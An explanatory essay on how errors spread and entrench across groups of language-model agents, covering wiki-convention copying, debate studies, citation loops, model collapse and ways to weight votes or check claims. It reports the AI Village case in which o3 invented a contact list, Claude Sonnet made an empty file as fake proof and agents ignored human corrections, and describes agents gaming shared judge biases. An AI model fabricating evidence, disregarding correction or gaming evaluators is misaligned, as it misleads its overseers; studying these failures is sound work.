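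The agents could call themselves anything, but they built their names from only 256 parts, such as "Helper" and "Scout". If two of the last ten names contained "Scout", about two of the next ten did too. The most recent 30 names predicted a newcomer's choice much better than the 30 before them, and the names on the page where the newcomer first wrote predicted it better still. The popular parts changed within days. "Watcher" was common on 17 June and "Scout" on 20 June, and the only apparent reason in each case was that an agent had used it first.

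De Marzo and colleagues tracked 17 pairs of competing wordings on the wiki, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a task. Agents again used each wording roughly in proportion to how often it appeared on the page. When the more common wording on the page differed from the more common one in recent use elsewhere, newcomers followed the page 72% of the time. Wording tended to become consistent within each page but different between pages.

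The study measured the spread of conventions, such as whether agents wrote "R4" or "#4". Neither form is wrong, and an agent has good reason to use the one that other readers will recognise. De Marzo and colleagues warn that whoever writes first could also plant claims about the right answer, but they did not test whether agents copied false answers in the same way.

The record also shows only what was available to each agent, not what it read. Agents on the same page often had the same task, so some of them may have chosen the same words independently. This is less likely for the coined terms, because an agent could hardly have known a label invented on the wiki without seeing it there.

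### What the copying rule implies

The agents did not copy perfectly. Some wrote "CONFIRMED" in capitals even when every earlier use on the page was in lower case. The rule for wording allows for such habits:

P(A) = a + (1 − a − b)s

The chance that the next agent writes form A is P(A) = a + (1 − a − b)s, where s is the share of A in view, a is the chance of writing A when only the rival form B is in view, and b is the chance of writing B when only A is in view. If a is 0.06, b is 0.03 and the two forms are equally common in view, P(A) is 0.06 + 0.91 × 0.5, or 51.5%.

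The rest of this part is a calculation from the rule, not a finding of the study. In the long run, the share of A settles where the next agent is as likely to write A as the share already in view. Setting P(A) equal to s gives s = a + (1 − a − b)s, so (a + b)s = a, and therefore:

long-run share of A = a / (a + b)

With the numbers above, this is two-thirds. The formula does not include the starting share, so the agents' built-in habit eventually determines the result.

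The overall share may take many entries to approach its long-run value. When agents see the whole page of n entries, each new entry changes the share by only about 1/n, and on average it closes a fraction (a + b)/n of the remaining gap between the current share and the long-run share. These reductions compound, so after n entries the fraction of the original gap that remains is roughly n to the power −(a + b).

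| Kind of wording | Average a + b on the wiki | Early lead left after 1,000 entries (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels coined on the wiki, such as "R4" or "#4" | 0.09 | 54% |
| Near-synonyms, such as "deadline" or "horizon" | 0.23 | 20% |
| Typographic habits, such as "CONFIRMED" or "confirmed" | 0.28 | 14% |

If a is 0.06 and b is 0.03, a page that starts with form B would still have only about 30% A after 1,000 entries, even though habit favours A by two to one. The early lead would take more than 100 billion entries to shrink to a tenth of its size. If agents saw only the latest 30 entries, half the lead would disappear after just over 100 more entries, because they would soon stop seeing the earliest ones.

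If facts spread by the same rule, an error the agents learned in training would act as their built-in habit. An archive user who posted the right date first could keep the error in the minority for a long time, but the error would gradually return. If the agents had learned nothing about a subject, the first writer's claim would last much longer, whether true or false.

### How group size changes the outcome

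Under the copying rule, an agent's habits stay the same whatever it reads. Real models can react less regularly to what they read, so a group's final answers may differ from what its members' first choices would suggest.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Two agents drawn at random each choose one of two words. They gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they do not. Each agent remembers only its last five meetings, and the game continues until almost everyone uses the same word. The researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate groups of different sizes.

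Interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways:

- **It magnified them.** A mild preference for one word became a strong tendency for the whole group to adopt it.
- **It created them.** All four models had nearly the same initial leanings between "her" and "his", but groups running on Qwen and Phi models tended to settle on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups tended to settle on "his".
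- **It overturned them.** For one of the 11 word pairs, single Llama agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more favoured the other.

A reversal is possible because a model's first choice does not determine how it responds to later meetings. For example, a model might start with one word slightly more often but be more likely to drop it after a failed match.

Larger groups were more predictable. With one word pair on which GPT-4o had no initial preference, groups of three settled on the eventual favourite 59.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for groups of ten, 98.1% for groups of a hundred and 100% for groups of a thousand. Chance early choices can decide the result in a small group, but they average out in a large one, where the model's typical responses determine which word wins. A developer who tested ten agents could therefore see either word win and not realise that a thousand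 agents would always settle on the same one.

The song experiment seems to show the opposite, since groups of 720 agents running on one model reached different results. This is probably because those agents saw running totals, which preserved the effect of the earliest choices, while agents in the naming game soon forgot those choices. The wiki calculation also suggests that an early lead lasts longer when the whole history remains visible.

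Flint's agents earned points for choosing the same word, and neither word was true or false. Each group also ran on a single model. The results show that testing one agent can give a misleading picture of how a group behaves, but they don't show how often groups would settle on false claims.

### Agents that read the same documents

Agents can also converge by reading the same sources, without reading one another. Song tested this with simulated cryptocurrency trading in *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference. All the agents had the same market data and could not communicate. Song varied only the share of retrieved documents they had in common.

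The average correlation between two agents' trades rose from 0.04 with no shared documents to 0.41 with all documents shared. The group's overall positions became more volatile, and average profits did not consistently improve.

Agents with the same good information should often act alike, so similar trades are not necessarily mistakes. But the experiment shows that hiding votes and banning discussion are not enough to keep agents independent.

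### When discussion corrects errors

Discussion sometimes improves answers, and the gains can be large. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave teams of models logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and one may do either. On puzzles with four characters, the share of majority answers that were completely right rose from 17% before discussion to 69% afterwards. With eight characters, it rose from 3% to 36%.

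Some of this gain may come from extra work rather than debate. The agents went through each puzzle again, one character at a time, and a stronger model could break ties. The experiment did not compare them with agents that did the same work alone. Still, the puzzles suit discussion, because an agent can check another's argument by reasoning, without outside information.

On ordinary exam questions, too, discussion corrected more answers than it made wrong. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, ran 6,925 debates, each among three copies of one model. Discussion changed the initial majority answer from wrong to right in 804 debates and from right to wrong in 251, a net gain of about 8 correct answers per 100 debates.

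Some of the 804 corrections started from a three-way tie rather than a mistaken majority. When three agents gave three different answers, the software took the alphabetically first one as the majority answer, so the debate could count as a correction if the agents then settled on the right answer. In the subset of debates with open records, the software had to break a tie in about a tenth of its majority counts. The share of correct majorities that discussion destroyed varied by model family, from none for the DeepSeek model to about 2% for Anthropic's model and an average of 25% across six Qwen models.

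Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, separated the effect of discussion from that of extra thinking. In each test, three copies of the same small model either debated a question or reconsidered it alone for the same number of rounds. Debate raised accuracy over an initial majority vote by 1.2 percentage points for two models and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 points for the third. It also raised the share of questions on which all three copies gave the same wrong answer, by 3.1 to 7.4 points compared with private reconsideration.

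Three agents that had debated for twelve rounds were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, by the formula for effective votes, on questions where they had initially disagreed. The figure for agents that had reconsidered alone was 1.70 to 2.10. A group can therefore become slightly more accurate while its unanimity becomes much weaker evidence that its answer is correct.

To find out when agents changed their minds, Batra and colleagues also made each agent answer right after reading the others' messages, before it had written any reasoning. Among agents that went on to change their answer, 49% to 65% had already settled on the new one, compared with 13% to 35% of those reconsidering alone. Much of the reasoning that followed probably justified a choice already made, so a persuasive transcript is weak evidence that the agents examined the claim.

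A good track record made a peer more persuasive than a prestigious job title did. Showing reputation scores during a discussion could therefore increase conformity. If those scores reward agreement, agents that share the majority's errors would gain the extra influence.

Whether discussion helps depends largely on which agents start with the right answer. In Batra and colleagues' debates, when two of three agents started with the same answer and all three later agreed, they settled on that answer 73% to 83% of the time. In the logic puzzles, agents in a correct majority kept the right answer more than 97% of the time, but agents in a wrong majority reached it only 3.6% of the time with the weakest model and 34.4% with the strongest. Teams did better when they began without a clear majority, perhaps because agents with the right answer then faced less opposition.

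Mixing models helps only if the stronger ones keep their correct answers after reading the weaker ones' arguments. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models that grade answers, found that when copies of one model initially disagreed, the others' faulty reasoning swayed the correct agent in 35% to 40% of cases. The best team of different models was right 84.5% of the time after debate, less than the 87.8% its strongest member scored alone. Wu and colleagues found modest gains from mixing models when the team included strong reasoners.

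Discussion helps least when all the agents start with the same mistake. *ReConcile* (2023) gives an early example in which several copies of ChatGPT began with the same wrong answer and kept it throughout the debate. If five of the hundred agents discuss the date of the bridge, more often than not the panel will have no archive user, so the agents will have nothing to debate. Most other panels will have one archive user and four agents that already believe the wrong date, and its argument will do little to persuade them unless they can check the archive themselves.

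## How accepted errors reach later sources, models and people

Once the hundred agents have accepted 1874 as the bridge's opening date, the mistake can spread beyond their knowledge base. A newspaper may print it, a developer may add the page containing it to a new model's training corpus, or a historian may look it up and believe it. The wrong date then appears in more places, so anyone who checks it is more likely to find a source that repeats it.

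### Citations that lead back to one source

Circular citation occurs when one source copies a claim from another and people then treat the copy as independent support. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named the Wikipedia version "citogenesis" in 2011.

In 2009, someone added a release year of 1991 to the Wikipedia article on the Casio F-91W, a digital watch that came out in 1989. The BBC repeated the wrong year in 2011. Primary sources still gave 1989, but the BBC article made the mistake hard to remove because the BBC is usually reliable. Editors restored the correct year only after KSNV, a television station, covered the mix-up in 2019 and gave them a published source to cite.

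If a claim starts out as likely to be true as false, and a source that is right 90% of the time supports it, the claim becomes 90% likely to be true. Three such sources raise the figure to 99.9% if they are independent, but it stays at 90% if two of them copied the third.

Agents can also produce the evidence that other agents rely on. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, while four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly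 told them it did not exist.

Invented references can spread through scholarly writing in much the same way. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes a manuscript sent to a journal he edits. It cited him for "Education governance and datafication", an article he never wrote. He searched for the title and found it listed elsewhere with a co-author and a different journal. According to Digital Humanities Now's summary of the post (2026), a growing number of papers cite the article as if it were real.

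Most invented references seem to vary from one answer to the next, but this one recurs. According to an analysis summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice*, it combines real authors, journals, dates and keywords in a predictable way. Once a few papers have cited such an article, a search may seem to confirm that it exists, because scholarly search engines list cited works as well as published ones, according to Information Matters. Tay (2025) notes in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that non-existent references are older than language models, and mentions one with 43 citations in Google Scholar.

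Non-existent references are becoming more common. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one such reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed only 30 non-existent references, in 14 papers, and calls them relatively rare. But at the conference with the most cases, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

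*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that 78.8% of the non-existent references in manuscripts sent to the preprint site arXiv get past its moderators, who are not expected to check reference lists systematically. These references then enter the databases that researchers and AI systems use to check whether a work exists. A claim with an invented reference may still be true, but a reader who counts its references will overestimate its support.

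### Training on other models' output

Developers collect much of their training text from the web, so a model's mistakes can become part of a later model's corpus. Suppose 90 web pages give a bridge's opening date as 1874 and 10 give the correct date, 1884. If a model always writes the more common date and its users publish that date on 100 new pages, 190 of the 200 pages will be wrong. The error's share of these pages will have risen from 90% to 95% without any new evidence.

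Rare facts can also disappear, because a model reproduces its training text imperfectly and tends to lose the rarest material first. A model trained only on that output cannot recover what the first one lost. Ilia Shumailov and several colleagues brought this problem to wide attention in 2024 with experiments that trained each model on the output of the one before. They called the resulting deterioration model collapse.

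Rarely mentioned facts can disappear quickly when models train on earlier models' output. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions the flood that closed the bridge, and each new model learns from a thousand sentences drawn at random from the last model's output. Even if every model reproduces the proportions in its training text exactly, there is a 37% chance that no training sentence mentions the flood after one round, and about an 84% chance after ten.

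### Splitting the data among several models

Shumailov's experiments followed a single line of models. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, asked whether several different models would take longer to degrade if they learned from one another's output. They compared groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 models. Each group began as copies of one small pretrained model, either OPT-125M or GPT-2.

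Each experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers divided a fixed set of Wikipedia passages equally among the models, and each model trained on its own share.
2. Each model wrote a continuation of every passage in its share.
3. The researchers pooled and shuffled the continuations, then divided them equally among the models as training text for the next round.

After each round, they measured the models' perplexity on a separate set of human-written Wikipedia passages. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely next words.

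| Models in the group | Original text per model (word fragments) | What happened over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800,000 | Best at the start, then rapidly worse |
| 2 | 400,000 | Good at the start, then rapidly worse |
| 4 | 200,000 | Best average over all ten rounds |
| 16 | 50,000 | Poor at the start, then gradually better |

The best number of models rose with the number of rounds. A single model had the best average over the first three rounds with OPT and the first two with GPT-2, but four models had the best average over ten rounds. In a longer test with OPT, the best number kept rising up to round 20. With a larger version of OPT, a single model deteriorated more severely, and the best number over ten rounds was 16.

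Groups of 16 did badly at first because each model trained on only a sixteenth of the human text. That is too little to learn from, and the text is most useful in the early rounds. Dividing the data among many models therefore hurts performance at first, and the group recovers only if the models train on one another's output for long enough.

Hodel and West suggest two reasons why the larger groups lasted longer. A model learns little from its own output, but another model's output may contain information it lacks. Each model in a large group also trains on less text per round, which helps once the text has become poor. The experiment changed both at once, but Hodel and West ran further tests and concluded that the amount of training text could not explain the whole difference.

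The results measure how well models predict Wikipedia's text, not whether the models' claims are true. Splitting a corpus at random would not remove an error that appears throughout it, because every share would contain copies of the error. As far as outsiders can tell, the companies behind today's leading models all try to use most of the web rather than dividing it among themselves.

### Fresh human text

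Critics of model collapse forecasts usually object that real developers keep old human writing after the first round and add new text. Both practices slow the decline. When Hodel and West replaced 10% of the model-written text with original Wikipedia text in every round, performance improved, most of all for the single model, but the best number of models hardly changed.

Fresh text can restore what a model has lost. If 100 of the thousand sentences in each round of the flood example came from the original source, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them mentioned the flood over ten rounds. But adding more human text from the web will not help if nobody has published the ledger page that records the flood.

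The supply of human text may also shrink. In *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026) built a mathematical model of an archive that people and language models both write and learn from. When they fitted it to Wikipedia data from before and after ChatGPT's release, the results suggested more additions by language models and fewer by people. This is weaker evidence than a count of who wrote each edit.

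Their equations also build in some of the decline. They set a language model's accuracy equal to its skill, which is always below 1, multiplied by the quality of the archive. If both are 0.9, the model is right 81% of the time, so each answer that enters the archive tends to lower its quality. A model that consults outside records or tests its answers could be more accurate than its corpus. In another respect, the equations underestimate the decline. They include a gate that admits more of the language model's text when that text is more accurate, but the vote in the hundred-agent example admits claims that the agents agree on, whether or not those claims are accurate.

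### Narrowing without retraining

Model output can lose variety before anyone trains on it. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had groups of three agents talk to one another with no set topic, goal or outside information. They ran 15 conversations of 1,000 rounds each, using five models that included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and did not retrain the models during the experiment.

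The agents kept using new words, but what they said stayed close in meaning to the start of the conversation. On a scale where 0 means the same direction of meaning and 1 means unrelated, the last 500 rounds were on average 0.19 from the first ten. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length ranged more widely.

Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of change, including different instructions, larger groups and a mix of models from different companies. None reliably widened the range of meaning while keeping the text coherent. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 made one model, Phi-4, use about 36 times as many different words, but its range of meaning shrank. A single model responding to its own output levelled off in a similar way, so conformity between agents cannot be the whole cause.

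A good conversation may keep to one subject, so staying near the starting point is not necessarily a fault. Kong and colleagues also measured how varied the statements were within each stretch of conversation, and that score fell by only 0.02 from early to late. Different models ended up in different places. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models in closed conversations stop exploring than that all models drift towards the same beliefs.

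If developers collect training text from long exchanges between agents, that text may already be narrow before the next model learns from it. Kong and colleagues say that human input might counteract this, but they did not test it. They did introduce random disturbances every 30 rounds, which made no reliable difference, but such disturbances don't add the knowledge that a person who has checked the original sources could.

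### From a chatbot to a medical journal

People can pick up a falsehood from a model or from the model's sources. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team published two blog posts and two preprints about bixonimania, an eye condition they had made up. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that the preprints thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and at least one stated outright that it was made up.

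By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing bixonimania as a real condition, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers responded to questions that mentioned only sore or discoloured eyelids, not bixonimania. The answers appeared so soon after the posts that they may have drawn on web search rather than training data. Either way, several companies' products repeated a claim that came from one small team.

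According to *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers in India cited the preprints as genuine in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which retracted the paper after the hoax came to light. The researchers may have found the preprints through a chatbot or an ordinary search, but they evidently had not read them closely.

### Human forecasters before and after ChatGPT

One case cannot show whether models have shifted people's judgement more generally. Theodor Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, which found a correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, also looked for such a shift among human forecasters on Metaculus. Spiro took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and compared the last group forecast on each before that month with the first one after 1 February 2023.

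The forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But both people and models tend to be closer to the truth than an old forecast is, so the two could move together without any influence. Spiro therefore estimated both effects at once:

change in forecast = constant + β₁ × (outcome − old forecast) + β₂ × (models' forecast − old forecast)

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. β₁ measures movement towards the truth, and β₂ measures any further movement towards the models. The estimate of β₂ was 0.023, which was not statistically significant. At that estimate, people moved about a quarter of a point towards the models when the models were 10 percentage points above the old forecast. The 95% confidence interval ran from a quarter of a point away from the models to three-quarters of a point towards them.

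The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so an effect of that size remains possible. A bigger weakness is that the second forecast was made in February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's launch and before the models in the comparison, such as GPT-4o, were released. The forecasters could not have copied those models' answers. At most, the result shows that early chatbots did not quickly move skilled forecasters towards errors that later models would share. These forecasters also had little reason to defer to a model, since their group forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models.

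Spiro's third study sorted questions into five categories, such as technology and health, and calculated how far people and models overestimated the chance of events in each. Before ChatGPT, the overestimates of people and models had a correlation of 0.87 across the categories. On technology, for example, people overestimated by 25.0 points and the models by 24.9. After ChatGPT, the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what we would expect if people were copying the models.

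Spiro concludes that the models learned biases people already had. This is plausible, but five categories are very few, and the later figure for technology is based on eight questions. The earlier resemblance could also arise because both sets of errors depend on many of the same outcomes. If fewer technologies arrived on time than anyone had reason to expect, people and models would both look overoptimistic.

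If Spiro is right, models are more likely to reinforce people's mistakes than to introduce new ones. Someone with a mistaken view might change it after talking to a colleague who disagrees, but a chatbot that learned the same view would confirm it. Human review would also be less useful, because reviewers would tend to miss the errors they share with the model.

### One adviser for every researcher

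A shared adviser can hold a community back even if it never gives false information. *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) simulates 100 researchers looking for the best way to study a problem. Each researcher's approach consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depends on five others. Improving an approach one choice at a time can therefore lead to a dead end, where changing any one choice makes the approach worse even though a much better combination exists.

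In each round, a researcher could copy a more successful colleague, ask an AI adviser, or change one choice at random and see whether it helped. The basic adviser picked one of the ten most successful researchers and recommended four of that person's choices. A personalised adviser tried all 16 combinations of the same four choices and recommended the one that worked best with the researcher's other 16 choices. Researchers followed the advice only if it improved their results.

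With the basic adviser, the community improved quickly and then settled on a worse approach than a community with no AI did. The researchers had become alike too soon, leaving better combinations unexplored. Personalised advice avoided this when researchers asked for it rarely, but not when they asked often. With frequent use, the community did best when only half the researchers had the personalised adviser. The half without it kept exploring, and the others could copy what they found.

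In a second version, researchers consulted the adviser instead of experimenting, and the basic adviser always produced the worst community. Late in the simulation, its suggestions usually made things worse. Researchers rejected those suggestions, but they had already used up a round by asking. However, when each choice in the problem depended on ten others instead of five, it helped to ask the personalised adviser more often.

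### What large-scale harm would require

None of these cases is a catastrophe. Bixonimania was supposed to cause sore eyes, and the watch's release year mattered to very few people. For a shared error to cause harm on a large scale, four things would have to be true together:

- Many people or automated systems rely on the claim.
- Few of them check it against anything except other models or sources that copied it.
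- Acting on it does serious damage.
- Nobody discovers the mistake until much of the damage has happened.

Suppose doctors make 10,000 decisions a day about a certain drug, 40% of them rely on a reference with the wrong dose, and other checks catch 95% of the resulting mistakes. After 30 days, 6,000 patients have had the wrong dose. If someone finds the error on the first day, 200 patients have had it. If checks catch 99.5% of mistakes but discovery still takes 30 days, 600 have.

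Because these numbers multiply, one strong safeguard can prevent most of the harm. But shared training can weaken several safeguards at once. If the pharmacist's software, the hospital's safety monitor and the reference work all run on models that learned the same wrong dose, they will catch fewer mistakes, and the error will take longer to discover.

Sharing a source makes errors happen together, but does not by itself increase their average number. If 100 hospitals use unrelated references and each reference fails on one day in a hundred, about one hospital has a problem on a typical day. If they all use the same reference, all 100 have a problem on one day in a hundred. The second arrangement is more dangerous if the hospitals depend on one another, for example to take patients when one has to close. But correcting the shared reference fixes the problem everywhere.

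How fast people discover an error depends mainly on how easily they can test it. The faulty PHP demonstrations attracted criticism within about ten hours, because any programmer could run them on an ordinary server. The watch's release year stayed wrong for about ten years. The most worrying errors would be in claims that matter a great deal but that nobody tests routinely, such as an assumption about a drug's long-term effects. Such an error could persist for years without causing the dramatic failures that usually prompt an investigation.

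### False consensus in risk frameworks

Reid and colleagues at the research organisation Gradient Institute wrote a framework on these risks for the Australian government, which published it through its AI Safety Institute in August 2026. The framework lists "model monoculture across agents" as a risk factor, a condition that makes failure more likely. Monoculture can lead to failures such as false consensus, in which agents working together agree on a wrong conclusion and reinforce it.

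Reid and colleagues describe two ways agents can come to share an error. Agents with the same training may make the same mistake independently, or agents may defer to one another because developers train models to be agreeable to users. They add that the problem is harder to manage when agents from different organisations meet on the open internet, where no organisation can find out which models the others use.

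Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* calls the same danger "monoculture collapse". The term refers to many agents failing together, unlike model collapse, in which models deteriorate as they train on their own output. The institute warns that such a failure looks like success to a supervisor, who sees several agents confidently agreeing. The concern was largely theoretical when the institute first described the danger in mid-2025, but *Scaling Sameness* says that evidence has since begun to confirm it.

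Both documents rely mainly on the 60% rate of matching wrong answers that Kim and colleagues found, part of which comes from chance and tempting wrong options. The documents also come from the same institute and share two authors. They are therefore not separate confirmations, and both warn against counting such sources as if they were.

Reid and colleagues cite experiments on conformity in which models gave up correct answers to match their peers, but they have much less evidence from actual use. They note that public databases record mostly dramatic failures, while companies rarely report the subtler ones they find internally. The AI Village case shows that agents can hold on to a shared falsehood even when people correct them, but the result was a few days of wasted work. The case also involved models from more than one company, so it is not a clear example of harm from shared training.

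### What could limit the damage

Better models should reduce the damage even if their remaining errors overlap more. By the formula for false agreement, two models that are each wrong 10% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2% of false claims. If their error rates fell to 2% and the correlation rose to 0.9, they would both accept only 1.8%. But comparing the two models would then reveal hardly any of the remaining errors, so people would need another way to find them. Web access helps newer models avoid inventing references, but it also exposes them to pages like the ones about bixonimania.

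Human checks have worked in some of these cases. A journal retracted the bixonimania paper, Metaculus forecasters outperformed the models, and in the simulation the researchers without an adviser kept finding better approaches. But Reid and colleagues warn that agents can produce work faster than people can review it, and that tired reviewers start approving it by reflex. People who check a claim by asking another chatbot have not consulted an independent source.

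Competition could help by rewarding a company whose model is right where its rivals' models are wrong. It is most likely to help where mistakes quickly cost customers money, as in software or trading. It is much less likely to help with the bridge, because a customer who believes the date is 1874 will think a model that gives 1884 is wrong. Companies also compete for the same customers and train their models on much the same public text. Hodel and West do not expect the market to provide enough variety by itself, and suggest subsidies for specialised models that learn from less common sources.

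## Ways to reduce shared errors and what they achieve

Someone can correct the bridge's opening date by checking the archive, no matter how many agents have it wrong. Other remedies change how a knowledge base scores its agents, combines their votes or chooses its contributors. These take less work per claim than checking, but most of them work only if someone has already checked some of the claims.

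### Checking the claim itself

An external check gives the same result whatever the agents expect. If all hundred agents gave 1874 as the opening date, the archive record would still show 1884.

The strictest kind of check is a proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It would accept a valid proof even if a hundred mathematicians expected the theorem to be false. People still have to read the theorem as written for the program to make sure it is the one they meant.

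Some other claims are nearly as easy to test. A programmer can run a supposed attack on a test server in minutes. Many claims in an encyclopedia are harder to test. The ledger that recorded a flood may have burned, or every surviving account may copy one newspaper. Measuring a drug's ten-year effects on people takes about ten years. Whether a reform reduced poverty depends on how researchers define poverty and on what would have happened without the reform. Retrieval makes checking easier, but only where someone has published a source that the search can find.

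A check can also be wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), a mathematical study of panels of judge models, shows that random errors in an outside measure of quality look exactly like an error that all the judges share. If the archive had the wrong date, every agent with the right date would appear to make the same mistake. A second outside measure solves this if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Afrin and Shihab recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge model. For the bridge, an engineer's report and a newspaper would work, provided neither copied the other.

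Checking all 1,000 questions in the example would correct all 100 errors. Checking only the 100 questions on which the agents disagree would do the same, because the ten archive users dissent from every error. Without those ten, the agents would agree on every question. A random sample of 100 questions would then find only about ten errors, and the consistency test described earlier would find none. Afrin and Shihab cite an earlier study of models that predict human preferences, in which choosing cases by the models' disagreement worked no better than choosing at random. People who maintain a knowledge base therefore need to check some claims at random, even if they check disputed claims first.

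### Scoring agents on checked questions

A reputation system can score agents against checked answers instead of the majority's verdict. Suppose the software scores the hundred agents only on 100 questions that someone has looked up in the archive, and the corpus is wrong on ten of them. The ninety agents that repeat the corpus's errors are each right 90 times and score 91/102, or 0.892. The other ten are right every time and score 101/102, or 0.990. This reverses the ranking from when the software rewarded agreement, which put the ninety above the ten.

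The ten still lose the vote because their weights add up to 9.9 and those of the ninety to 80.3, which gives the ten 11% of the total.

A standard formula makes more of differences in accuracy. If voters err independently on a yes-or-no question, the best weight for a voter that is right with probability p is the logarithm of its odds:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

This gives each archive user a weight of 4.62 and each of the ninety a weight of 2.11, which raises the ten archive users' share to 19.5%. The ten would win under this formula only if each had a perfect record on about 390 million checked questions. The ninety matching votes are one piece of evidence repeated, but the formula counts them as ninety separate pieces.

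The result changes if the software counts agents that make the same errors as one source. The ninety agents then get one vote in total, and the ten also get one because they all read the same archive.

| How the software weights votes | Share held by the archive users | Answer chosen where the corpus is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 10.0% | Wrong |
| By agreement with the majority | 9.1% | Wrong |
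| By accuracy on checked questions | 11.0% | Wrong |
| By log-odds on checked questions | 19.5% | Wrong |
| By accuracy, with one vote per source | 52.6% | Right |
| By log-odds, with one vote per source | 68.6% | Right |

Grouping alone would produce a tie, and the scores on the checked questions break it. Looking up 100 of the 1,000 questions corrects about ten errors directly, and applying the new weights then corrects the other ninety.

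Grouping agents by source also requires questions with verified answers, because agents can agree simply by being right. Two agents with separate sources that are each right 99% of the time agree on at least 98% of yes-or-no questions, so software that grouped agents by agreement would put them together. It should compare their errors instead, which requires enough verified questions to find those errors. If the corpus is wrong on 10% of questions, a random sample of ten has a 35% chance of missing all its errors, while a sample of 44 has a 1% chance.

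Real models share only some of their errors, so the software would have to give their votes less weight the more errors they share, instead of counting them as one vote. Operators could also cheat by adding different deliberate mistakes to copies of one model, so that each copy looked like a separate source.

### Combining votes that are not independent

Researchers have tried to automate this discounting. They cannot rely on averaging, which cancels random errors but leaves shared ones in place. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their scores cuts random error to 29% of one evaluator's, but it reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would.

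*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for weighting judge models that doesn't require anyone to supply correct verdicts. It compares the scores that several judges give to the same items and finds which judges' scores rise and fall together. It then separates links between particular judges from a few hidden factors that affect many of them. One factor should be real quality, while another might be a preference for long answers. The method treats the factor behind the strongest shared variation as quality and weights the judges accordingly.

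Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 small judge models. On six sets of numerical ratings, CARE came closer to human ratings than four other methods. Its largest gain over a majority vote was a 26.8% cut in error, but on that dataset its error was only 9% lower than that of plain averaging. On six sets of either-or judgements, one version of CARE beat the majority vote every time, once by 81.4% to 60.0%. The other version did worse than the majority vote on three of the six.

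In one of their tests, which is especially relevant to a knowledge base, adding a fake citation to answers moved the panel's average score by 0.33 points on a ten-point scale. It moved CARE's score by 0.23, so the fake citation still had most of its effect.

CARE's main assumption fails in the hundred-agent example. The strongest shared signal there is the corpus that ninety of the agents have in common, including its errors, so the method would mistake that signal for quality and treat the agents that use the archive as outliers. When the assumption is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest adding a small set of human-rated items.

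Afrin and Shihab prove that judges' scores alone cannot distinguish a good item from one that every judge overrates by the same amount. Each score is the item's true quality plus that judge's error, so raising the true quality by two points and lowering every judge's error by two points leaves all the scores unchanged. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence or a further assumption.

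Agents can also exploit the errors that judges share. An agent can write many drafts and submit the one that the judges score highest, which may just be the one they overrate most. Afrin and Shihab's upper limit on this overrating grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of drafts, so going from 10 drafts to 1,000 raises the limit by 73%, apart from any constant bias. Adding judges reduces only the errors that they do not share.

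A few hundred human judgements can correct some shared biases. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) simulated panels of 20 judges with a common bias and used 100 or 400 human labels to adjust their scores. This worked even when the judges' preferences were the opposite of people's, because the software could learn to reverse the scores. It worked worst when the judges were nearly identical and measured something unrelated to people's preferences, with an error about twice the reference level even with 400 labels. Reversing or reweighting such judges' scores doesn't help because the scores contain too little information about what people prefer.

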